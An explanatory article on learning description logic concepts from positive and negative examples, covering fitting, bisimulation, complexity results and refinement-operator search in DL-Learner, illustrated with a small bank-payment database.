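# Learning description logic concepts from labelled examples, and whether they are easier to inspect than neural classifiers

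## What does it mean to learn a concept from a database?

Description logics are formal languages for describing things by their kinds and their relations to one another. They came out of work on knowledge representation in the 1980s and now underlie the Web Ontology Language (OWL), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for defining a field's vocabulary so that a computer can reason with it. SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology, defines its terms in such a logic. The basic unit is the concept, or class expression, which is a formula with one free variable that is true of some objects in a database and false of the others. For example, "accounts that pay someone who pays a criminal" can be written as a concept.

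An expert usually writes the formula that defines a concept. In concept learning, a person instead supplies some objects that the concept should be true of and some that it should be false of, and a program looks for a formula that classifies them correctly. Neural networks can also learn to classify objects from this kind of input, but a formula is appealing because a person can read it and a program can check it. How useful this is depends partly on what the symbols in the formula mean, and they don't always mean what an English reader expects.

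### Facts and concepts

Here, a database is a finite set of facts, each in one of two forms. A fact of the form A(a), such as Business(b1), means that the object a is an instance of the concept name A. A fact of the form r(a,b), such as pays(a1,b1), means that the role r, a named binary relation, links a to b.

The running example is a database of ten bank accounts and twelve facts. Seven of the facts are payments and five are labels.

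| Account | Whom it pays | Whom that account pays |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 (Business) | c1 (Criminal) |
| a2 | p1 (Personal) | c1 (Criminal) |
| a3 | b2 (Business) | nobody |
| a4 | b3 (Business) | d (no label) |

Accounts a1 to a4 have no labels, and c1 and d make no payments. This is a toy example, but its structure is realistic. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, also represents accounts as nodes and transactions as directed edges. One of its datasets is a real interbank network of 452,816 accounts and 4,732,130 transactions. Its edges also carry amounts and times, which the toy example omits.

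The standard language for concepts over such data is ALC, which Manfred Schmidt-Schauß and Gert Smolka introduced in 1991. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (Funk, Jung and Voellmer, 2025) gives the usual definition. The simplest concepts are the concept names, plus ⊤ (true of everything) and ⊥ (true of nothing). Five constructors build larger concepts from smaller ones. Two of them use an object's r-successors, which are the objects it bears the role r to. For example, an account's pays-successors are the accounts it pays.

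| Form | Plain reading | Example | True of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬C | not C | ¬Business | a1, a2, a3, a4, p1, c1, d |
| C ⊓ D | C and D | Business ⊓ ∃pays.Criminal | b1 |
| C ⊔ D | C or D | Business ⊔ Personal | b1, b2, b3, p1 |
| ∃r.C | some r-successor is C | ∃pays.Business | a1, a3, a4 |
| ∀r.C | all r-successors are C | ∀pays.Business | a1, a3, a4, b2, c1, d |

The last row may look wrong. Why it is right comes out below.

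We can work out what a nested concept is true of by starting from the inside. In ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal, the innermost concept, Criminal, is true of c1 only. So ∃pays.Criminal is true of the accounts that pay c1, which are b1 and p1. The whole concept is therefore true of the accounts that pay b1 or p1, which are a1 and a2. Each step is a simple pass over the database, so checking a given concept against given data takes little computation, and most of the computation goes into finding the concept.

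Concepts are also first-order formulas in a compact notation. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Separability of Incomplete Data under Ontologies*, spell out the translation, under which ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal becomes

∃y (pays(x,y) ∧ ∃z (pays(y,z) ∧ Criminal(z))).

The variable x is the formula's free variable. Every quantifier in an ALC concept takes one step along a role from the current object, and there is no way to refer back to an object already visited. No ALC concept can therefore express "pays an account that pays it back", although this is easy to write in first-order logic and natural to look for in payment data. ALC concepts also can't name individual objects, so "is a1 or a2" is not available as a trivial answer to a learning problem.

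Allowing only some of the constructors is often useful. The fragment EL keeps only "and" and "some r-successor is", which rules out negation, "or" and "all". For example, ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal is an EL concept.

### Fitting and size

Suppose a bank's investigators have marked accounts a1 and a2 as the kind they are looking for, and a3 and a4 as not. The first two are positive examples and the last two are negative examples. A concept fits the examples if it is true of every positive one and false of every negative one. Funk and colleagues define an example as a pair of a database and an object in it, so different examples may come from different databases. Here all four come from the same database.

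Fitting is a demanding condition because a single wrong answer on an example rules a concept out. But it is also weak, because it doesn't constrain how the concept classifies the other six accounts or any account the bank opens next year.

If one concept fits the examples, many do, since adding "and ⊤" to it gives another that fits. Learners therefore need a way to choose, and they most often prefer short concepts. The size of a concept is the number of nodes in its syntax tree. A role name shares a node with its quantifier, so ∀r.(A ⊔ B) has size 4, with one node each for ∀r, ⊔, A and B.

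So what is the shortest concept that fits the four accounts? The example is small enough to settle this by hand.

The five candidates of size 1 are ⊤, ⊥, Business, Personal and Criminal. None of the four examples is labelled Business, Personal or Criminal, so each candidate gives the same answer on all four and cannot separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

There are fifteen concepts of size 2, because any of ¬, ∃pays and ∀pays can go in front of any of the five concepts of size 1. The negations fail for the same reason as before. Each of the four accounts pays exactly one account, so ∃pays and ∀pays are equivalent on these four. A concept starting with either one fits only if the concept after the quantifier is true of b1 and p1 (the payees of the positives) and false of b2 and b3 (the payees of the negatives). Business is true of b1 but not of p1, and Personal is true of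 p1 but not of b1. Criminal and ⊥ are true of none of the four payees, and ⊤ is true of all of them, so no concept of size 2 fits either.

There are 95 syntax trees of size 3. Fifty of them join two size-1 concepts with "and" or "or". These do not involve payments, so they cannot separate the four unlabelled accounts. Another fifteen negate a size-2 concept. One of these would fit only if the size-2 concept were true of exactly the negatives, which is also impossible because no size-1 concept is true of the payees b2 and b3 but false of the payees b1 and p1.

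The remaining thirty concepts start with a step along pays, followed by a size-2 concept D. Again, D must be true of b1 and p1 and false of b2 and b3.

- If D is a negation ¬X, then X must be true of b2 and b3 and false of b1 and p1, which is impossible as before.
- If D is ∀pays.X, then D is true of b2 whatever X may be, because b2 pays nobody. That brings in a3, a negative.
- If D is ∃pays.X, then X must be true of c1, whom b1 and p1 pay, and false of d, whom b3 pays. Only Criminal manages this.

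So D is ∃pays.Criminal, the step in front of it can be either quantifier, and exactly two concepts of size 3 fit:

∃pays.∃pays.Criminal, "pays some account that pays a criminal"

∀pays.∃pays.Criminal, "pays only accounts that pay a criminal"

A fitting concept exists here, but other labelled examples may have none of any size. This happens when a bisimulation, a matching that shows two objects are indistinguishable in the logic, links a positive example to a negative one.

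### What "all" is true of

The two concepts agree on all the examples but differ elsewhere in the database. ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal is true only of a1 and a2. ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal is true of a1, a2, b2, c1 and d, which is half the accounts in the bank.

The extra three are the accounts that pay nobody. In ordinary English, "everyone it pays deals with criminals" suggests that the account pays someone, but the logical version doesn't require this. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* (Funk, Jung and Voellmer, 2026) defines ∀r.C as "at most 0 r-successors are not C". *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) defines the corresponding operator of modal logic in the same way, as a count of exceptions that equals zero. An account with no payees has no exceptions, so the condition holds, which logicians call vacuous truth.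 This also explains why, in the table of constructors, ∀pays.Business is true of a criminal account that pays no businesses.

An account can also satisfy the version with "some" but fail the version with "all". If an account pays both b1 and an honest electricity company, the electricity company is an exception to "all", so a launderer could evade that version by paying one ordinary bill.

Requiring at least one payment repairs the "all" concept, giving ∃pays.⊤ ⊓ ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal, which is true of a1 and a2 only. Its size is 6, twice that of the unrepaired concept, and a learner that prefers short concepts has no reason to choose it, since no example is an account that pays nobody. Neither the four examples nor the preference for short formulas favours one of the two size-3 concepts over the other, so someone has to look at them.

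The tie is partly due to notation. In the 2025 definition, ∀ is a separate constructor and counts as one node. Jung and colleagues use a grammar with only ¬, ⊓ and ∃, in which ∀r.C is shorthand for ¬∃r.¬C. In that grammar, ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal becomes ¬∃pays.¬∃pays.Criminal, which has five nodes, so ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal is the only shortest fit. The two grammars can express the same concepts but may rank them differently by length.

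### What people want fitting concepts for

Funk and colleagues mention three applications in the 2025 paper, and they ask for rather different things.

A fitting concept can explain a labelling that already exists. For example, given users who visited a web page and users who did not, the concept describes what sets the visitors apart. For the bank, ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal could describe what the investigators had in mind when they marked a1 and a2. Reproducing their four decisions does not show that they did have it in mind, since its "all" counterpart reproduces the same decisions.

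A learned concept can also serve as a query. The user picks out a few objects that the answer should include and a few that it should not, and the system works out the query. In *Fitting Horn DL Ontologies to ABox and Query Examples*, Grosser and Lutz (2026) trace the idea to Moshé Zloof's 1975 work on databases. Jung and colleagues describe a user who can give example answers and non-answers but cannot formulate the query. Such a user may well be unable to judge the resulting formula by reading it, and will probably judge it by the accounts it returns. The vacuous cases would at least stand out among those accounts, because a user who asked for accounts like a1 and a2 would not expect to see b2.

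The remaining use is to define a term. If the database already contains a concept name such as Suspicious, an engineer can take the objects under that name as positive examples and the others as negative, learn a concept C, and record that Suspicious means C. *Learning Problem*, a documentation page for the widely used learning tool DL-Learner, treats this as a separate task. The engineer must exclude the name itself from C, or the learner will define Suspicious as Suspicious. The documentation also puts more weight on short, readable results here than in other tasks, which makes sense because other people will build on the definition.

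The tool's stated problem is looser than exact fitting. The goal is a concept that is true of "all/many" positive examples and "none/few" of the negative ones. Real labels contain mistakes, and fitting a wrong label exactly can require a long, useless formula. The tool also handles the case with no negative examples, where the definition of fitting gives no guidance because ⊤ fits any set of positives. The documentation warns against both ⊤ and the opposite extreme, a list of the examples, which OWL can express but ALC cannot.

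Jung and colleagues add two more cases from the literature. If one object is the only positive example and everything else is negative, a fitting concept picks out that object. If there is just one positive and one negative example, a fitting concept describes a difference between them.

### Richer languages and missing facts

ALC has no way to look backwards along a role, to count, or to compare numbers, and practical learners often add all three.

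Inverse roles reverse a relation, so that ∃pays⁻.Business is true of any account that some business pays. Counting, under the name of qualified number restrictions, replaces "some" with a number, as in (≥ 2 pays.Business), "pays at least two businesses". Numeric features attach values to objects and compare them with a threshold, as in (balance ≥ 10,000). Funk and colleagues combine all three in one example in the 2026 paper:

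Elephant ⊓ Male ⊓ ((weight ≥ 3t) ⊔ (≥ 2 childOf⁻.Female)).

This concept is true of male elephants that weigh at least three tonnes or have at least two daughters. It still fits on one line, but a reader has to notice that childOf⁻ runs from parent to child, because reading it the other way would change "daughters" to "mothers".

An ontology adds general statements to the facts in the database. For example, Bank ⊑ Company means "every bank is a company". A learner can then use what follows from the facts and the ontology together.

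Under the closed world assumption, a fact missing from the database is false, so b2 pays nobody and d is not a criminal. Under the open world assumption, a missing fact is merely unknown. The answers above all rely on the closed world assumption. The account a4 fails to satisfy ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal only because d has no label. If d later turned out to be a criminal, a4 would satisfy the concept, which would then no longer match the investigators' marking.

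### The same task with weights

Concepts and neural networks can compute the same kind of function. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) defines a node classifier as any function that takes a graph and one of its nodes and returns true or false, which covers both. They represent that function differently. In the graph neural networks that Nunn and colleagues study, every node carries a list of numbers. Each layer sums the lists of a node's successors, multiplies that sum and the node's own list by matrices of weights, adds a fixed vector and clips the results to lie between 0 and 1. The network returns true if a weighted sum of the node's final numbers reaches 1, and false otherwise. A very small network of this kind can compute ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal. It gives each account the number 1 if it is Criminal and 0 otherwise, then twice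 replaces every account's number with the sum of its payees' numbers, clipped at 1. Only a1 and a2 finish at 1.

Training rarely produces anything so tidy. The classifier of Lim and colleagues, which is a different design, takes up to 50 numbers about each transaction, and its first layer alone has up to 3,200 weights at the narrower of the two widths they tried. The weights also have no fixed reading. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a trained network for a given function may have its neurons reordered, rescaled and entangled. Weights can sometimes be read, however. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the AI model Astra worked directly on network weights and passed all 478 test instances whose weights had been constructed by a program. On six families of problems with learned weights, its average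 pass rate fell from 100% at the easiest level to 84% at the hardest.

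## When does a fitting concept exist?

When the database is complete and there is no ontology, some ALC concept fits a set of labelled examples unless a positive example and a negative example are indistinguishable, meaning that every ALC concept is true of both or of neither. A program cannot test for this by trying every concept, because there are infinitely many, but it can look for a bisimulation that relates the two examples.

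### Matching objects

A bisimulation is a set S of pairs of objects that meets three conditions for every pair (x, y) in S:

- x and y have the same concept names.
- For every role r, each r-successor x′ of x has a counterpart y′ among the r-successors of y, with (x′, y′) also in S.
- For every role r, each r-successor y′ of y has a counterpart x′ among the r-successors of x, with (x′, y′) also in S.

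Two objects are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains them as a pair. Because matched successors must themselves have matching successors, the conditions apply along every chain of roles.

If x and y are bisimilar, every ALC concept is either true of both or false of both. We can prove this by induction, starting with concept names and building up to larger concepts. Concept names agree on x and y by the first condition, and "not", "and" and "or" preserve this agreement. Now suppose that ∃r.C is true of x. Then C is true of some r-successor x′ of x, and y has an r-successor y′ that is bisimilar to x′. Since C is smaller than ∃r.C, the result already holds for C, so C is true of y′ and ∃r.C is true of y. The same reasoning works from y to x, and ∀r.C needs no separate treatment because it is equivalent to ¬∃r.¬C.

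Conversely, objects in a finite database that satisfy the same concepts are bisimilar. Divroodi, Ha and colleagues (2017) prove a version of this for ALC and several extensions in *On the possibility of correct concept learning in description logics*. Suppose x and y satisfy the same concepts, but x has an r-successor x′ that differs in some concept from each of y's r-successors y₁, …, yₖ. Then for each yᵢ, either that concept or its negation gives a concept Cᵢ that is true of x′ and false of yᵢ. So ∃r.(C₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Cₖ) is true of x and false of y, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires y to have finitely many successors because a concept cannot contain infinitely many parts.

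### Sorting the ten accounts

Partition refinement finds all the bisimilar pairs at once. It first groups objects by their concept names. In each later round, it splits any group whose members differ in which groups their successors belong to, and it stops when a round changes nothing. It runs as follows on the bank's ten accounts.

| Stage | Groups |
|---|---|
| Start | {b1, b2, b3}, {p1}, {c1}, {a1, a2, a3, a4, d} |
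| After round 1 | {b1}, {b2}, {b3}, {p1}, {c1}, {a1, a3, a4}, {a2}, {d} |
| After round 2 | ten groups of one account each |

In round 1, the Business accounts separate because b1 pays into the Criminal group, b3 pays into the unlabelled group and b2 makes no payments. Among the unlabelled accounts, a2 separates from the rest because it pays a Personal account, and d separates because it makes no payments. a1, a3 and a4 stay together because each pays a Business account, and the Business accounts were still one group at the start of the round. By round 2 that group has split, so a1, a3 and a4 separate too.

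No two of the ten accounts are bisimilar, so for each of the 1,024 possible sets of accounts, some ALC concept is true of exactly the accounts in that set. A fitting concept would therefore exist even if the investigators had marked accounts by tossing a coin, so the existence of one is weak evidence of a pattern.

Every round of the procedure except the last increases the number of groups, so a database of n objects needs at most n rounds. Funk and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, use a variant whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the database. They merge bisimilar objects before they search for a concept, and the effect varies widely between datasets. On the Lymphography benchmark, merging leaves all 148 objects in place, so every labelling of them has a concept that fits it perfectly. On Hepatitis, merging reduces 6,812 objects to 9 groups when the language is ALC.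 If a positive and a negative example fall into the same group, no ALC concept can fit both. Adding comparisons of numeric features raises the number of groups from 9 to 3,720.

### Accounts that differ only in number

Suppose the bank adds an account a5, which pays b1 and a new Business account b4, which also pays c1. Like a1, a5 has no label and pays only businesses that pay a criminal, but it pays two such businesses.

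The pairs (a1, a5), (b1, b1), (b1, b4) and (c1, c1) form a bisimulation. The definition allows both of a5's payees to have the same counterpart, b1. If the investigators mark a1 as positive and a5 as negative, no ALC concept of any size fits, and adding inverse roles would not help.

The counting concept (≤ 1 pays.⊤), "pays at most one account", does separate them, because it is true of a1 and false of a5. To characterise what counting concepts can separate, we need a stricter matching, called a counting bisimulation. It requires that for every set of r-successors of x there is an equally large set of r-successors of y, with a one-to-one matching between the two sets inside S, and likewise from y to x. The two payees of a5 cannot be matched one to one with the single payee of a1. Partition refinement needs only a small change, which is to compare how many successors two objects have in each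 group instead of only whether they have any.

*Learning Description Logic Concepts* (2019) gives an example in which "author of at least two things" separates two people whom no ALC concept can separate, even with inverse roles. Such cases also occur in real data. Funk and colleagues used the YAGO knowledge base to build 120 learning problems about people's children, spouses and gender. In each problem, a counting concept fits and no ALC concept does. One of the counting concepts is (≤ 3 children.⊤) ⊓ (≤ 1 children.∃spouse.⊤), which is true of people with at most three children, of whom at most one has a spouse.

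So a failure to fit is always relative to a language. The labels may be wrong, or the language may be unable to express the distinction the investigators had in mind. The test doesn't show which, but it does identify the pair of examples to check.

### Building the concept

Partition refinement also yields the fitting concept if the program records why each pair of objects separated. For example, a1 and a4 separated in round 2 because their payees, b1 and b3, had separated in round 1. The payees had separated because b1 pays c1, a criminal, while b3 pays d, which has no label. Criminal is true of c1 and false of d, so ∃pays.Criminal is true of b1 and false of b3, and ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal is true of a1 and false of a4. The same method gives a concept for each of the four pairs.

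| Positive | Negative | Concept true of the positive only |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | a3 | ∃pays.∃pays.⊤ |
| a1 | a4 | ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal |
| a2 | a3 | ∃pays.Personal |
| a2 | a4 | ∃pays.Personal |

For each positive example, join its concepts with "and". The result is true of that positive and false of every negative. Then join these results with "or", so that the whole is true of every positive and still false of every negative:

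(∃pays.∃pays.⊤ ⊓ ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal) ⊔ (∃pays.Personal ⊓ ∃pays.Personal).

This concept fits, but it has size 13, while the shortest fitting concept has size 3. It also has one clause for each positive example, like a list of cases, and doesn't capture what a1 and a2 have in common. The construction in the proof by Funk and colleagues gives even larger concepts, because it distinguishes each group from every object outside it.

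Divroodi and colleagues show a milder case of the same problem in a worked example of their learning algorithm, which splits groups and keeps a concept for each. The target is the set of people with at least three children. The algorithm happens to split by sex first, so it returns "male with at least three children, or not male with at least three children". This is correct, but the conditions on sex are unnecessary.

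When no concept fits perfectly, the groups also determine the best possible result. Every concept gives the same answer on all members of a group, so the best answer for a mixed group, one with both positive and negative examples, is the label of the majority. The minimum number of mistakes is the sum of the minority sizes over all groups. Suppose a1 and a2 are positive and a3, a4 and a5 are negative. The only mixed group in ALC is {a1, a5}, so the best ALC concept gets four of the five examples right, whereas a counting concept can get all five.

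Funk and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for ALCQ, which is ALC with counting, and for its extensions by inverse roles (I), numeric features (f) or both, the largest of which is ALCQI(f). The algorithm runs in polynomial time and computes a concept that fits as many examples as any concept in the language can. They write that this surprised them. Inverse roles and features add little difficulty because a program can turn them into ordinary facts beforehand. For each fact pays(a,b), it adds a reversed fact under a new role name, and for each balance v that occurs in the data, it adds a concept name meaning "balance at least v". The polynomial-time result holds only if the program stores each repeated part of the concept once and refers back to it.

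### Why smaller languages can be harder

One might expect fitting to be easier in a language with fewer constructors, since there are fewer concepts to consider. In the worst case it is harder. Funk and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that the existence of a fit takes polynomial time to decide when both "and" and "or" are available, and that the problem is NP-hard in fragments that lack one of them. There is no known polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. (If a fragment has negation, either connective is enough, because C ⊔ D is equivalent to ¬(¬C ⊓ ¬D).)

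The case with both "and" and "or" is easy because, as the construction above shows, a learner can handle each pair of examples separately and then combine the answers. Without "or", a single description has to be true of all the positive examples, so a choice that suits one may rule out another.

The hardness proof encodes SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables satisfies all of its clauses. Each clause becomes a positive example with two roles, r₀ and r₁, which stand for setting the next variable to false or true. A path through the example ends at an object labelled F exactly when the chosen values satisfy the clause. The concept ∀r₀.∀r₁.F encodes the assignment "x₁ false, x₂ true", and it is true of all the positive examples exactly when this assignment satisfies every clause. The single negative example has no object labelled F, which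 excludes trivial concepts such as ⊤.

The two clauses "x₁" and "not x₁" cannot both hold, so no single path works for both examples. A fragment with only "all", or with "all", "some" and "and", therefore has no fitting concept. With "or", ∀r₁.F ⊔ ∀r₀.F fits, because each example can satisfy a different half. "Or" makes the problem easy because the positive examples no longer need to have anything in common. The 2025 paper also has a duality argument that swaps "and" with "or", "some" with "all", and positive examples with negative ones, which shows that the dual fragments are hard too.

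The question is harder still for EL, which has only "and" and "some". The product of a1 and a2 shows everything they have in common that EL can express. Its objects are pairs of accounts. A pair has a label if both members have it, and one pair pays another if each member of the first pays the corresponding member of the second. Here (a1, a2) pays (b1, p1), which pays (c1, c1), which is Criminal. This chain gives ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal, the shortest fit.

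Suppose instead that a2 and a3 are positive and a1 and a4 are negative. The pair (a2, a3) pays (p1, b2), but p1 and b2 share no label and b2 pays nobody. The most specific EL concept true of both positives is therefore "pays some account", which is also true of the negatives, so no EL concept fits. The ALC concept ∃pays.Personal ⊔ ∃pays.¬∃pays.⊤, "pays a personal account or pays an account that pays nobody", does fit.

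In the general case, a fitting EL concept exists exactly when no negative example simulates the product of the positive examples. A simulation is a one-way bisimulation, in which the negative example must have every label and successor that the product has but may have more. The product grows exponentially with the number of positive examples, which makes this difficult to check. With ten accounts and five positives, it can contain 100,000 combinations. *Fitting Ontologies and Constraints to Relational Structures* (2025) notes that the check is EXPTIME-hard and uses the problem to show that fitting whole ontologies is hard. EXPTIME-hardness is a stronger result than NP-hardness because it proves that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

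*Learning Description Logic Concepts* points out that allowing "or" risks overfitting, because a concept can then separate the examples without generalising from them. Languages without "or" avoid that risk, but they can separate fewer examples and tend to need more computation in the worst case.

### How long a distinguishing concept may have to be

Even a better learning method cannot always find a short concept. The 13-node concept had an equivalent of size 3 on the marked accounts, but Figueira and Gorín (2010), in *On the Size of Shortest Modal Descriptions*, construct databases in which two objects can be distinguished only by a concept of exponential size. They work in modal logic, which with one role is ALC in another notation. Their interest comes from programs that generate noun phrases such as "the kid carrying a red ball".

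Their construction needs one role r and no concept names. At level 0, x₀ has one r-successor and y₀ has none, so φ₀ = ∃r.⊤ separates them. Each further level adds five objects:

- u, whose only successor is xₙ
- v, whose only successor is yₙ
- w, whose successors are both xₙ and yₙ
- xₙ₊₁, whose successors are u, v and w
- yₙ₊₁, whose successors are u and v

The only difference between xₙ₊₁ and yₙ₊₁ is w. To pick out w, a concept has to express that it has one successor like xₙ and another like yₙ, which takes two copies of the previous formula:

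φₙ₊₁ = ∃r.(∃r.φₙ ⊓ ∃r.¬φₙ).

Figueira and Gorín prove that this doubling is unavoidable. They use a game in which one player follows links to expose a difference between two objects, and the other tries to match each move. The first player's smallest plan that wins against every reply has the same number of endpoints as the shortest separating formula has leaves. At level n, that number is 2ⁿ.

| Level n | Objects | Links | Fewest leaves possible | Nodes in φₙ, written out | Nodes in φₙ, repeats stored once |
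|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 28 | 46 | 32 | 219 | 27 |
| 10 | 53 | 91 | 1,024 | 7,163 | 52 |
| 20 | 103 | 181 | 1,048,576 | 7,340,027 | 102 |

The last two columns show why the polynomial-time result depends on storing repeated parts once. A computer can store φ₂₀ in 102 nodes and evaluate it quickly, but written out as a single formula it has more than seven million. Naming each level and defining it from the level before would keep every line short, but a reader would still have to follow a chain of twenty definitions to learn what the last one means. Figueira and Gorín note that this kind of sharing doesn't carry over to noun phrases, whose length is typically proportional to that of the written-out formula.

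Fitting concepts can also require exponential length in smaller languages. Figueira and Gorín prove this for the modal counterpart of EL, with and without negated concept names. On the databases they use for the version with negated names, adding "all" reduces the required length from exponential to linear, so a richer language sometimes has much shorter fits. Their upper bound on length is exponential in the square of the number of objects. *The Size of Interpolants in Modal Logics* (2025) improves this kind of bound to a single exponential, using partition refinement to build formulas for each group of objects.

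These databases are artificial, and real data about bank accounts or patients may not require such concepts. But the results show that examples can have a fitting concept without having one that a person can read. Even when a learner finds a long concept, a short one may also fit. Figueira and Gorín cite a class of chain-like databases on which partition refinement can produce formulas whose length exceeds any polynomial bound, even though every object in those databases has a description of linear length. To find out whether a long concept has a short alternative, a learner has to search by size, which is NP-complete even with one positive and one negative example.

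## How do learners search by refining a concept step by step?

Searching concepts in order of size quickly comes to require a lot of computation, and many practical learners instead search from general to specific. They begin with ⊤ and repeatedly replace a concept with more specific ones until one of them fits the examples.

A concept C is more specific than D if, in every database, each object that satisfies C also satisfies D. For example, ∃pays.Criminal is more specific than ∃pays.⊤, because an account that pays a criminal pays someone. This ordering lets a program discard many candidates at once. The positive example a2 does not satisfy ∃pays.Business, so it does not satisfy any of the more specific concepts either, and the program can discard them all.

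The method comes from inductive logic programming, the study of how to learn logical rules from examples. Badea and Nienhuys-Cheng brought it to description logics in *A Refinement Operator for Description Logics* (2000), with an operator for ALER, a language without "or". Lehmann and Hitzler developed it for ALC and some extensions in *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators* (2010), and built it into DL-Learner.

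### What a refinement operator can and cannot do

A downward refinement operator is a rule that takes a concept and returns a set of concepts that are at least as specific. Applying it again and again, starting from ⊤, produces a search tree. Four properties are desirable:

- A finite operator returns finitely many refinements of each concept.
- A complete operator can get from any concept to every strictly more specific one, or to an equivalent of it, in some number of steps.
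- A proper operator never returns a concept equivalent to the one it started from.
- A non-redundant operator never reaches the same concept by two different routes. (Concepts that differ only in the order of their parts, such as A ⊓ B and B ⊓ A, count as the same.)

Lehmann and Hitzler prove that no operator for ALC is finite, complete and proper at once. Suppose one were. It would turn ⊤ into finitely many concepts, none of them equivalent to ⊤. Choose a number n larger than the number of nested quantifiers in any of these, and consider the concept

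¬∃paysⁿ.⊤ ⊔ ∃paysⁿ⁺¹.⊤,

where ∃paysⁿ stands for ∃pays repeated n times. This concept is true of an account unless the longest chain of payments starting there has exactly n steps.

Any concept D that is more general than this one and has fewer than n nested quantifiers is equivalent to ⊤. If D were false of some account, the longest chain from that account would have exactly n payments. Adding one more payment at the end of the chain would leave D false, because D depends only on what lies fewer than n steps away. But the longest chain would then have n + 1 payments, which would make the long concept true, and D would also have to be true because it is more general. This is a contradiction. (The full proof first arranges the data as a tree, so that no shortcut leads to the end of the chain.) Therefore, none of the operator's refinements of ⊤ is more general than the long concept. Since refinement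 only makes concepts more specific, the operator can never reach the long concept.

Completeness also conflicts with non-redundancy. The concepts ∀pays.Business, ∀pays.∀pays.Business and so on form an infinite list in which no concept is more specific than another. A complete operator must be able to refine each of them to ⊥. If it reaches only finitely many ways of writing ⊥, which is a mild assumption, two concepts on the list must lead to the same way of writing ⊥. The operator is then redundant, because it can reach that form from ⊤ by two routes.

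Giving up one property makes the others achievable, though sometimes only with a useless operator. An operator that returns every strictly more specific concept at once is complete and proper, but it gives the search no structure. Lehmann and Hitzler construct a complete and finite operator by padding concepts with "and ⊤", which doesn't change the concept's meaning. Given a concept with k copies of ⊤, it also returns all strictly more specific concepts of up to k symbols. This refutes a claim by Badea and Nienhuys-Cheng that no complete and finite operator exists for ALER.

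An ideal refinement operator, meaning one that is finite, complete and proper, exists for EL but not for ALC. The concept that rules one out for ALC uses "or" and "not", which EL lacks. Lehmann and Haase construct an ideal operator for EL in *Ideal Downward Refinement in the EL Description Logic*.

Taking only the smallest possible steps is meant to keep the search from skipping anything, but it makes progress slow. In the bank's vocabulary, a smallest step down from ⊤ leads to Business ⊔ Personal ⊔ Criminal ⊔ ∃pays.⊤. This concept is true of every account except d, which has no label and pays nobody, so the step rules out one account in ten. An operator that takes only smallest steps also cannot reach every concept from ⊤, even in AL, a language much weaker than ALC.

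### The operator in DL-Learner

Lehmann and Hitzler chose completeness and properness, and handled infinity and redundancy in the search algorithm. An incomplete operator may miss the only solution, but a program can work through an infinite set of refinements a little at a time.

The refinement operator can move from ⊤ to a concept name, a negated name, ∃pays.⊤, ∀pays.⊤, or several of these joined with "or". It can refine other concepts by adding a condition with "and" or by refining a part in place, as when ∃pays.⊤ becomes ∃pays.Criminal. If an ontology arranges the names in a hierarchy, the operator descends one level at a time. It tries Company before Bank, and never reaches Bank by this route if Company already misses too many positive examples. It also uses statements about what a role can connect, so if only chemical compounds have atoms, it does not combine Person with hasAtom.

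These rules alone do not give a proper operator. They allow a step from ⊤ to ∃pays.⊤ ⊔ ∀pays.Business, "pays someone or pays only businesses", which is true of every account, even one that pays nobody. Forbidding the step would keep the search from reaching useful concepts beyond it, such as ∃pays.Criminal ⊔ ∀pays.Business. So the program keeps refining equivalent concepts and returns the first ones that differ in meaning.

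Because a concept can have infinitely many refinements, the program generates them only up to a length limit, which it can raise later. This works because no step shortens a concept, and only finitely many steps in a row can leave the length unchanged. The search can also reach the same concept by different routes, so the program puts the parts of each concept into a fixed order and checks whether the result is already in the tree. This check typically takes about 1% of the running time and avoids the much slower work of finding out which examples satisfy a duplicate concept.

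The version for richer languages can also refine "some" into "at least two", then higher numbers, up to the largest number of successors of any object. For numeric features, it tries a limited set of thresholds, each midway between two values in the data. It is no longer complete because it cannot reach every possible threshold.

### From ⊤ to a fit for the bank's examples

DL-Learner's search always expands the candidate with the highest score. In the 2010 version, the score is

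accuracy + 0.5 × (gain in accuracy over the parent) − 0.02 × n.

Accuracy is the fraction of examples that the concept classifies correctly. The number n is the length up to which the program has generated the candidate's refinements, and each expansion raises it by 1. The penalty therefore falls on long concepts, and also on short ones that the program has expanded many times. A concept that misses too many positive examples is "too weak", and the program never expands it. If the user allows no errors, a concept is too weak if it misses even one positive example.

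A quantifier and its role name count as two towards length here, but as one towards the size used earlier, so ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal has length 5 and size 3.

The positive examples are again a1 and a2, and the negative ones a3 and a4. The table shows some of the candidates, with missing facts counted as false.

| Candidate | Length | Examples it is true of | Accuracy | Score when generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
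| ⊤ | 1 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Criminal | 1 | none | 0.50 | too weak |
| ¬Criminal | 2 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ∃pays.⊤ | 3 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| ∃pays.Business | 3 | a1, a3, a4 | 0.25 | too weak |
| ∃pays.Personal | 3 | a2 | 0.75 | too weak |
| ∃pays.∀pays.Criminal | 5 | a1, a2, a3 | 0.75 | 0.795 |
| ∃pays.∃pays.⊤ | 5 | a1, a2, a4 | 0.75 | 0.795 |
| ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal | 5 | a1, a2 | 1.00 | 1.045 |

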